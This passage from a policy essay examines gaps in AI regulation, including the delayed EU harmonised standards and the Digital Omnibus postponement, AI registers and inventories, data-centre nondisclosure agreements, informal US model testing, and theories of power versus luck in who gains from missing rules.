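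In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of late 2026 for the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the national organisations would skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The shortcuts also weakened the enquiry, the only stage at which people outside the committee can comment.

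The first standard appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider needs to keep its systems compliant. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first of a series. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In May, the standards on risk management and cybersecurity were still drafts at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard.

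Much of this delay comes from the difficulty of the subject. Laboratory tests can show how quickly a toy burns but not how much discrimination is acceptable. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the requirements' level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. It also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, because its concept of risk differs from the AI Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to other people, so accepting the ISO standard would have protected people less, although it would have saved time.

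That decision also counts against the idea that industry simply controlled the process. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants preferred best-practice advice to enforceable requirements. If those companies had been in control, they could have adopted something like the ISO standard early. Their resistance to stricter drafts may still have slowed the work, but nobody has shown that they deliberately stalled it.

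### The Digital Omnibus

Companies argued that they could not prepare for duties whose details did not yet exist. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause the month before. A Commission spokesman ruled one out within days of the companies' letter, but on 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act that included a delay.

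The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Anyone who delayed the standards could therefore have delayed the law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that in March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a negotiating position that replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also has fixed dates, but they are the latest ones the Commission had proposed.

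| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

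For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A provider that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring product launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030.

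Opponents of the delay included trade unions and digital rights groups. In November 2025, 127 organisations asked the Commission to abandon its wider plans to loosen digital laws. The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern in January 2026 and suggested that legislators consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Critics won some concessions. The Commission had wanted to stop registering systems that providers exempt through the high-risk filter, but legislators kept the registration requirement and only shortened the form.

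Legislators also added the ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed. In early January 2026, people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The ban covers systems intended to create such material. It also covers other systems if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban applies from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the Omnibus took effect.

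Legislators did not wait for a standard to define "reasonable and adequate", although the phrase is no more precise than "appropriate level of accuracy". The comparison has limits, because a provider can avoid most of the risk by blocking sexual images altogether, whereas a hiring company can't stop assessing applicants. Still, legislators were willing to impose an imprecise duty quickly when they considered a harm urgent.

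### Were late standards the real reason?

The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and both problems were real. The standards bodies' announcement in October 2025 meant that most standards would arrive after the original start date, and the Commission proposed the delay less than four weeks later. The lack of standards also affected how some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, could be assessed. A provider that follows harmonised standards may assess these systems itself, but without them it must use an outside assessor, and hardly any were ready.

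For most other listed uses, however, a provider assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. Without standards, compliance is more expensive and less certain for these companies, but still possible. Legislators also postponed duties that need no technical standard, such as the requirement that employers tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Employers might reasonably ask which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was supposed to answer that in guidelines by February 2026 and missed the deadline.

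When the standards were late, the Commission could also have written substitute rules, which the Act calls common specifications, but it chose to wait for the private bodies. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to write such rules and might issue guidance instead. Writing them would not have been easy, because it would have required much of the same technical work as the standards.

Political pressure for lighter rules began before the committee missed its first deadline. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the Omnibus to reports on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and to a November 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". In September 2025 Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk rules. According to ComplexDiscovery, Arba Kokalari, one of the members who led Parliament's work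 on the bill, presented it as a way to keep technology companies in Europe.

Difficulty therefore explains the late standards well, but the Omnibus only partly. The postponement covers more than the missing standards can justify, and the wish to help European companies probably explains much of the rest. Many officials held that wish out of a sincere conviction about economic growth. The bill was also decided openly, with recorded votes, so Dahl's method suits it better than the concept of a nondecision.

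Under the new dates, most of the standards should be available well before the duties begin to apply in December 2027. If legislators then postpone the duties again, late standards can no longer explain the delay.

### The withdrawn liability law

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Under ordinary negligence law, a claimant has to prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's model. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

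The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Governments had shown little enthusiasm, and a member of Parliament drafting one committee's opinion had called the directive premature. But Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the bill, wanted to continue and argued that withdrawal would benefit large technology companies. Parliament had not yet voted, so the Commission was predicting a deadlock before negotiations could show whether there would be one. The withdrawal fits the softening that Mark and Morison describe, but the Commission's stated reason could still be true.

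People injured by AI still have claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. They can sue for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

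The directive therefore protects a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program reasonably well, but not a job applicant wrongly rejected by software, because it does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. The applicant can use discrimination law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant presents facts that suggest it. But rejected applicants may struggle to find those facts, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that they have no general right to see information about the person who got the job. The withdrawn directive's disclosure rules might have helped them.

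The Omnibus's delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties also affects injured people. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Until the high-risk duties apply, a claimant can't rely on a breach of them to establish that presumption.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

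The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. In it, NIST advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them, measure them and act on them. NIST worked more openly than the European committee does, publishing drafts, inviting comments from anyone and making the result free. But no general federal law requires companies to follow the framework.

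The framework also leaves the hardest question, how much risk to tolerate, to the organisations that use it. The company with the hiring software could follow every step and still decide that 95% overall accuracy is enough. Leaving that question open made the framework easier to finish than the European standards, which have to be precise enough for an authority to check compliance.

Voluntary guidance can later become part of binding law. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies that follow NIST's AI guidance a defence in some cases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate recognised standards, though not to adopt any particular one. In each case, legislators or officials could build on existing guidance instead of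 inventing technical details.

A government can easily change guidance that no one is legally required to follow. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called for revising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The administration did not need Congress to do this because the framework is not law.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models explains how developers can meet duties that the AI Act already places on them. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but still has to fulfil those duties. In the US, by contrast, a company generally breaks no federal law by ignoring NIST's framework. If its system injures someone, however, a court may treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

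## Gaps that last because information is missing

An official who wants to turn voluntary guidance into a binding rule usually has to show that an activity does harm. The company or agency that carries out the activity often holds the evidence, and without a rule it doesn't have to share that evidence. The gap can then sustain itself, because legislators don't adopt a rule until someone demonstrates the harm, and nobody can do that without the data.

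This circle can continue without anyone acting in bad faith, because a lack of information can itself keep complaints low. Suppose, for illustration, that software at a welfare agency wrongly refuses 200 people a year, one in ten of them appeals, and one in twenty of those who appeal suspects the software. The agency then receives one complaint about the software each year, and its officials could honestly conclude that the software works well. If the agency had to tell claimants about the software, all 20 people who appealed would know to question it.

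When regulators lack the evidence to justify reporting rules, accidents, leaks and lawsuits can supply it. Legislators can also require reports before anyone has proved harm. California and New York did this for internal deployment, though regulators there still know little about what developers run.

### Undone science

In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) used the term "undone science" for socially important research that affected groups want but nobody funds. They thought that it often stays undone because no group has both the money and the interest to do it. One of their examples was "green" chemistry, which replaces hazardous industrial solvents with harmless ones. They urged other sociologists of science to study non-decisions as well as decisions, including projects that scientists never began and methods they rejected without serious consideration.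 They conceded that nobody can calculate the correct balance of research topics, so a charge of neglect is always open to dispute.

Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) tied the idea more closely to the people affected. *Undone Science* defines it as research that social movements or civil society groups have identified as worthwhile but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. This partly answers Polsby's objection to outsiders who pick an absence to suit themselves, because somebody has asked for the missing research. They argue that research follows the interests of privileged groups, who set most funders' priorities, but they call this only a tendency.

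One case concerns chemicals that contain chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and a joint US-Canadian advisory commission wanted governments to presume that the whole class was dangerous. Regulators instead examined one substance at a time, and the public had to prove harm. There were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of such substances and by-products. Assessing 50,000 of them at a rate of 100 a year would have taken 500 years. The burden of proof therefore determined whether most of these chemicals were allowed before anyone had studied them.

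A regulator that had to prove the dangers of each AI model separately would face a similar problem, since developers might replace a model before the study ended. But a presumption of danger restricts harmless products along with harmful ones.

Officials can also reject research that residents do themselves. People living near chemical plants in Louisiana used cheap devices called buckets to sample the air for a few minutes at a time. In 2001 activists announced that a sample taken near an oil refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State experts rejected such comparisons because the legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. The experts were right that a few minutes of air can't establish an annual average, but residents wanted to know whether short bursts of pollution made them ill, which an average can't show.

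Standards helped the residents too, who had their samples analysed by a method the federal government recognised. This gave the results some credibility, and in the town of Norco, Shell began its own extensive monitoring programme.

More research would not always have led to strong enforcement. Undark's *Undone Science* describes Avalon, a Pennsylvania town whose residents had complained about a nearby coke plant since the 1950s. Nobody systematically tracked their illnesses, so a mother who suspected that the pollution had contributed to her sons' autism had no way to find out. The county did, however, have data showing that the plant often exceeded its emissions limits. It could have fined the plant up to $8.2 million for violations on 330 days, but it imposed only $300,000.

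### Canada's AI register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted the entries by user, developer, status and use of personal data. They also coded the descriptions for what they revealed about the software, the organisation around it and the judgment of the staff who use it. They treated omissions as findings, for example when an entry for software that classifies people did not mention possible errors.

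About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees to use. Many entries promise faster work, but few explain what training the staff receive, how they check the software's output or when they may overrule it. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Its entry hardly explains how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a check.

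The register names suppliers, so Das and colleagues could calculate that outside vendors developed 38% of the systems and the government 43%, and that Microsoft alone accounted for 46 systems. But the entries contain little information about the consequences of depending on a vendor, such as how the government protects personal data when a foreign company maintains the software.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues could not establish whether officials had excluded it or listed it under another name. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI, which would explain its absence. If that is the reason, the definition of AI determines which software the public can learn about, and the register does not help applicants whom Chinook affects.

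The study examined descriptions, not what happens in government offices, so a department may train its staff well and not mention it. Das and colleagues list no fields for training, error rates or appeals, so an official could complete an entry honestly and leave out all three. That looks more like inadvertent inaction than concealment, although the form's designers could say whether anyone had suggested adding those fields.

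Poor compliance with an existing duty is harder to excuse. A 2019 government directive requires departments to assess the effects of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a public assessment. This suggests that the public lacks information even where a disclosure duty exists, although the directive doesn't cover every automated tool, so departments didn't necessarily break the rule in the other 96% of cases.

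### Inventories before remedies in North Carolina

Even a complete register would not give anyone a way to correct a mistake. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in North Carolina, which published an AI roadmap in July 2026. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the roadmap appeared and four afterwards. They also read 49 policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina. For the documents on the state's own AI systems, they recorded which duties had taken effect and whether an affected person could invoke them.

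Agencies already had to keep inventories of their AI systems. They also had to notify people the systems might affect, but by its own terms, the policy requiring this notice created no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI-specific right in force to challenge or correct a decision. Someone refused public benefits can appeal under general law, but has little reason to question the software if they don't know the agency used any.

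Inventories came first largely because they were easier to create. The governor can order agencies to list their systems, but a right to sue requires a statute. An inventory also fits existing office routines, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One council member said of the difference, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Two AI bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee since 2025, though they mainly concern deepfakes, professionals who use AI, and developers.

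These explanations come from people who helped to write the policy, and Gaikwad and colleagues did not interview residents. One council member reported hearing from vendors more often than from constituents, and another said that nobody on the council represented communities opposed to data centres. But the first member also said the industry was "begging for guardrails", so the interviews do not establish that companies kept remedies out of the roadmap.

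Inventories have also outlasted other federal protections. Agencies have had to keep them since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people about some uses of AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements and kept the inventories.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that legislators who see an inventory and a roadmap may assume that the state already governs AI well enough. They have not shown that this happens. The roadmap recommends a channel for public feedback by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. The warning will look justified if officials miss those dates and cite the inventories as sufficient protection.

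### Data centres and nondisclosure agreements

Local officials help decide whether a company may build a data centre and on what terms. Residents can influence those officials only if they know about the project. In November 2025 Abigail Whittington heard that a data centre might be coming to Shreveport, Louisiana, and asked the mayor and several state legislators about it. According to Type Investigations (2026), none gave her an answer, and all had signed nondisclosure agreements that barred them from revealing details. The Texas Tribune describes residents elsewhere who look for signs of construction plans themselves and press officials at meetings.

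The best count comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data centre. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 localities (81%) had at least one non-disclosure agreement. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the same numbers but refers to projects instead of localities, which seems to be a mistake, since Bonds and Newby surveyed localities.

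Other counts suggest that the practice is common, but they cover only selected projects. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found nondisclosure agreements in a majority. Spotlight PA (2026) obtained at least eight that Pennsylvania officials had signed. Wisconsin Watch found them in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, but officials had also kept the other three secret, so banning the agreements would not guarantee openness.

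In Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, residents learned the details too late to affect the decision. Five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated with the developer, Applied Digital, had signed agreements. The board approved the $3.6 billion project in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a heated town hall in June, residents asked about water, power and the environment. Officials said that a study had found negligible effects but that they would not release it.

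The nondisclosure agreements are unusually good evidence of how an issue stays off the agenda. Officials signed them, and the board's director told reporters that Applied Digital had required them. Until the board voted, residents' worries had little chance of becoming an issue, which comes close to a nondecision in the 1963 sense. Earlier disclosure may not have changed the outcome, however. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents organised against a project after discovering it, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that it was on hold amid challenges to its environmental review. But in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, officials refused to sign nondisclosure agreements and published the full contract for a $10 billion data centre, which is going ahead despite residents' concerns.

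Secrecy also weakens local officials when they negotiate with developers. A developer that deals with many towns knows what each one accepted, while each town sees mainly its own deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that researchers struggled to find signed agreements on what developers would give communities in return. A town that can't find these agreements may not know that it could ask for a limit on water use or a payment towards new power lines.

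Secrecy had become a political liability by late 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that at least 75 data centre projects were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of the year, while the number of opposition groups more than doubled, from 396 to 833. These figures do not measure the effect of secrecy, because people also oppose data centres over noise, water use and electricity bills. But Saxena (2026) reports in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that speakers at an industry conference attributed part of the opposition to nondisclosure agreements. At least 14 Ohio municipalities have banned or restricted data centres.

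In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned confidentiality agreements for data centre projects handled by state agencies under his control. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised that year to stop using them with local governments, although OpenAI kept an exception for some business information. The promises don't always bind partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two such agreements between its partners and a state agency.

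### Testing advanced models in the United States

Companies asked officials to keep information secret in the data centre cases, but the US government also keeps its own secrets about how it tests advanced AI models. Earlier in 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page policy framework that recommended against a new federal AI regulator and did not mention safety tests for these models. Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* argued that officials were nevertheless steering the technology through export controls, purchasing and permits. It cited the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

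A June executive order then called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

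Export controls are binding law, so the regulatory silence here is only partial. No published standard specifies what tests a model must pass, how long a review may take or how a company can contest the result. Export-control law does little to fill that gap, because in 2018 Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual public-comment requirements and the ordinary route to court review.

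Because of this silence, officials can let one company release a model and delay a similar model from another without explaining the difference. A developer that doesn't know the standard also has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, perhaps by not criticizing it publicly. That would be a case of anticipated reactions in which companies fear the government. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 may be an example, but the company may also have agreed that the model needed a cautious release.

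An informal scheme can be defended. Models change faster than officials can write regulations, and the government may have found a serious danger in Anthropic's models that required immediate action. Outsiders can't judge this without more information, which the administration was refusing to provide in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Congress therefore has little evidence for deciding whether to put the tests into law, limit the Commerce Department's power or leave both alone.

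The refusal was deliberate, but its motive is uncertain. Officials may want to protect sensitive findings, may not have finished writing the procedures, or may prefer to keep their discretion. If security is the main reason, they should be able to publish the procedures and withhold only the dangerous details. The US and British AI safety institutes did something similar in November 2024, when they published a joint report on their tests of a Claude model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

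### Disclosures that respect good reasons for secrecy

Data centre developers have several reasons for confidentiality. Saxena reports that they don't want competing towns to know which sites they are considering, and that their engineering plans may contain trade secrets. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told reporters that the main reason was securities law. An unannounced project can affect a listed company's share price, and a nondisclosure agreement helps keep local officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said that companies share more with officials who have promised confidentiality.

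These reasons are strongest while a company is comparing sites. By the time officials are preparing to vote, the company has usually chosen its site, and a public announcement would remove the insider-trading problem. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* favours local bans but also describes less drastic models, such as the 90-day period that Pima County, Arizona, uses so that agreements expire before officials vote.

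Security, trade secrets and privacy each justify withholding particular details, which leaves a good deal that public bodies could release.

| Reason | What could stay confidential | What a public body could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Test questions, unrepaired weaknesses, and the exact signs that make border software flag a traveller | The types of danger officials test for, the standard for release, the time limit for a review, and how to contest a decision |
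| Trade secrets | Engineering designs, source code and financing terms | Expected water and power use, tax breaks, backup generators, suppliers' names and error rates |
| Privacy | Individual files, and statistics on groups so small that readers could identify someone | Total numbers of decisions, appeals and corrected errors, with separate figures for larger groups |

Some information is too sensitive to publish but still useful to an independent inspector. A government could let experts with security clearances examine the full results of its model tests and publish their conclusions. The public would have to trust the experts, but officials would find it harder to hide a weak test or an arbitrary decision.

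American environmental law has for decades required disclosure while protecting trade secrets. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required many industrial plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year. Regulators do not first have to prove that a plant has made anyone ill. A company may withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency and disclose the general type of chemical. A similar rule for AI would require a company or agency to justify each omission, while residents and researchers could start studying the rest of the data.

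## Who gains when there are no rules

A company that doesn't have to disclose how its AI system performs gains from that freedom, whether or not it asked for it. Any arrangement benefits somebody, so this gain doesn't prove that the company prevented a disclosure rule, though people often infer that it did. Polsby pointed out that proving some people benefit from the status quo doesn't prove that they created it, maintain it or could stop it from changing.

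### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in an article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. In Lukes and Haglund's account of his terms, an actor's luck is the chance that it gets what it wants if it does nothing. Its decisiveness is how much its effort raises that chance. Power is the ability to overcome resistance, so an actor that can defeat more opposition has more power. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

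Suppose a developer wants a legislature not to adopt an inspection duty. While few legislators have heard of the idea, it has a 90% chance of failing if the developer does nothing and a 95% chance if the developer lobbies. The developer's luck, its chance of getting its way without lobbying, is 0.90, and its decisiveness, the amount lobbying adds to that chance, is 0.05. After a serious accident, the duty has a 30% chance of failing without lobbying and an 80% chance with it, so luck falls to 0.30 and decisiveness rises to 0.50. The developer is more likely to get its way before the accident, but its lobbying makes ten times as much difference afterwards. A researcher who counted only successes would wrongly conclude that lobbying mattered more before the accident.

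Keith Dowding used Barry's distinction to warn against the "blame fallacy", the belief that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. The powerless may simply be unable to organise. Dowding called a group systematically lucky if it regularly gets what it wants without acting, because of how society is structured. A start-up that sells hiring software in a state without AI laws fits this description. Even if it has never hired a lobbyist, it benefits because legislators are busy and rejected applicants struggle to find one another.

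Lukes and Haglund object that an advantage that recurs year after year can't be due to chance. Scandinavian countries have market economies too, but they distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, so political choices must affect how well business owners do. Lukes and Haglund also argue that positions that look arbitrary at one moment often have a history. In John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining valley, the mine owners won open conflicts, then gained control of the agenda, and eventually met little resistance from the miners.

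American internet law has a similar history. In 1996, Congress chose to protect websites from most liability for what their users post, and online services of the time supported that protection. A social network founded in 2004, by contrast, was lucky to start under the law.

If someone gains from the absence of rules, that is a good reason to investigate where the advantage came from, but it doesn't make today's beneficiary responsible for it. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes disagree about whether to call such cases power. Lukes reserves the word for identifiable people or groups who could have made a difference. Hayward also applies it to social constraints that nobody controls, provided they are significant, unequal and possible to remedy. They agree that people can share political responsibility for correcting an outcome without being to blame for it. A legislature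 can therefore have a duty to protect job applicants even if nobody conspired to leave them unprotected.

### Can the beneficiary respond to a challenge?

Under Dowding's test, a group is powerful rather than merely lucky if it can respond when somebody challenges its interests. The leading AI developers passed this test in California, where they won amendments to SB 1047. The start-up with the hiring software would probably fail it alone, though it might do better through a trade association.

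A company's response to a bill is evidence of its power only if the response changes the result. Advertising against a bill that was going to fail anyway does not meet that test. Even a successful response does not explain why there were no rules earlier. Developers who could weaken a bill in 2024 may have had nothing to do with the absence of one in 2019, when few legislators had thought about advanced models.

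The test can also miss power that works without any visible response. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he says a word. On Barry's and Dowding's view, someone who benefits without acting is merely lucky, but the godfather is plainly powerful. Abizadeh proposes asking whether an outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. For a missing rule, the question is what legislators would have done if the company had wanted the rule. The company was lucky if they would still have done nothing, but if they would have followed its wishes either way, it had power over them even if it never contacted them.

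OpenAI is a rough example. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable models, and Congress did not create one. Unless Altman privately wanted the request to fail, Congress was not simply doing what OpenAI wanted, so its silence at that time is poor evidence of the company's power.

### Four kinds of gain

A missing rule can save a company compliance costs, reduce its liability, leave it free to act and let it control what others know. These gains differ in size and in how easy they are to measure.

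Compliance costs are the easiest to estimate. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected human oversight to cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. By that estimate, the 16-month delay in the high-risk duties saves that organisation roughly €6,700 to €10,700 per system. These figures are all forecasts. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what the independent verification missing from California's and New York's laws would cost.

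Avoided liability is harder to calculate, because claims that nobody brings leave no record. It may also be smaller than it looks, since general law still applies, and copyright law can cost a large developer far more than a new AI law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books, while SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

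Freedom of action means a company decides for itself when a model is safe enough to use or release. This freedom could be worth more than the savings on paperwork. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a three-week inspection would delay $300 million of revenue, probably many times the inspectors' fees. These figures are hypothetical, and companies don't publish real ones.

Control of information has no market price, but it helps preserve the other gains. People who can't find out how a system failed will struggle to sue its maker or persuade a legislator that the system needs regulating.

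### Gains and losses by group

The table lists the most likely gains and losses for each group. Only compliance costs have usable estimates, so nobody can add up the columns to determine whether society gains overall.

| Group | Likely gains from silence | Likely losses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Freedom over internal use and release; control of test results | Certainty about their legal duties; a standard that binds less careful rivals |
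| Smaller AI firms | No fixed compliance costs | A recognised way to prove that their products are safe |
| Companies that deploy AI | Lower oversight costs | Information about the systems they buy, for which they may still be liable |
| Security agencies | Freedom to use AI in secret | Outside warnings that a system is faulty |
| Users | Earlier and sometimes cheaper products | Information about risks, and a simple way to complain |
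| Workers | Jobs at firms that grow faster | Notice that software is assessing or monitoring them |
| People harmed | None as victims | Evidence, and sometimes any remedy |

Regulation can both burden and help smaller firms. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't judge quality, sellers of bad products can drive out sellers of good ones. A hospital that can't tell a careful start-up's diagnostic software from a careless competitor's may buy from a famous company instead. A trusted standard would help the careful start-up if the start-up could afford to comply.

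Users do lose something when regulators act. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans may have gained better data protection, but they had to wait for the model.

General law can work slowly for people harmed by AI. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition error, and the city paid him $300,000 in 2024. Williams could challenge the technology because detectives had revealed that they used it. Job applicants wouldn't know to do the same if no one told them that software had rejected them.

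Regulatory silence also shifts costs to the public. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulates only how people use AI, the police have to pursue every case, while the developer may have little duty to prevent the next one. Ball considers it unjust to leave taxpayers with that burden. The argument is more persuasive coming from Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

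Fraud victims, rejected applicants and monitored workers have the same difficulty organising that Dowding saw in Gary. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Dowding's reply to critics, links powerlessness to such collective action problems. A developer, by contrast, can justify hiring a lobbyist to protect a single product. Companies benefit from this difference even when they don't lobby.

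### The stock market after the midterms

Share prices might offer a way to estimate the total that companies gain from silence. If they fall when investors expect new rules, the fall should reflect the profits those rules would take away. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) links the losses of Thursday, 5 November 2026 to the Democrats' victory two days earlier, as Smith does.

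The timing doesn't fit well. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that on Wednesday, when investors knew the result, the American market had its best day in three months. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5% and ended 11.9% below its October record, so it must already have been about 7% below that record before Thursday.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) points to causes besides doubts about the returns on AI spending. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which made it harder for smaller cloud companies to raise money. South Korea's main index also fell 5.3%, which suggests a wider retreat from AI shares, although Korean chipmakers also depend on American data centres.

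The losses suggest that investors were more worried about restrictions on data centres than about rules on AI models. Reuters reported that during Thursday's trading, Microsoft and Alphabet, which would have to comply with rules on models, fell about 2%, while the data centre operator Applied Digital fell more than 14%. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that voters had just supported restrictions in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. Mollman also cites a *Newsweek* scorecard that rated the two parties in Congress similarly on several AI issues but differently on data centres. One investor told NPR that AI regulation was a concern, so it may also have contributed to the losses, but nobody can say how much.

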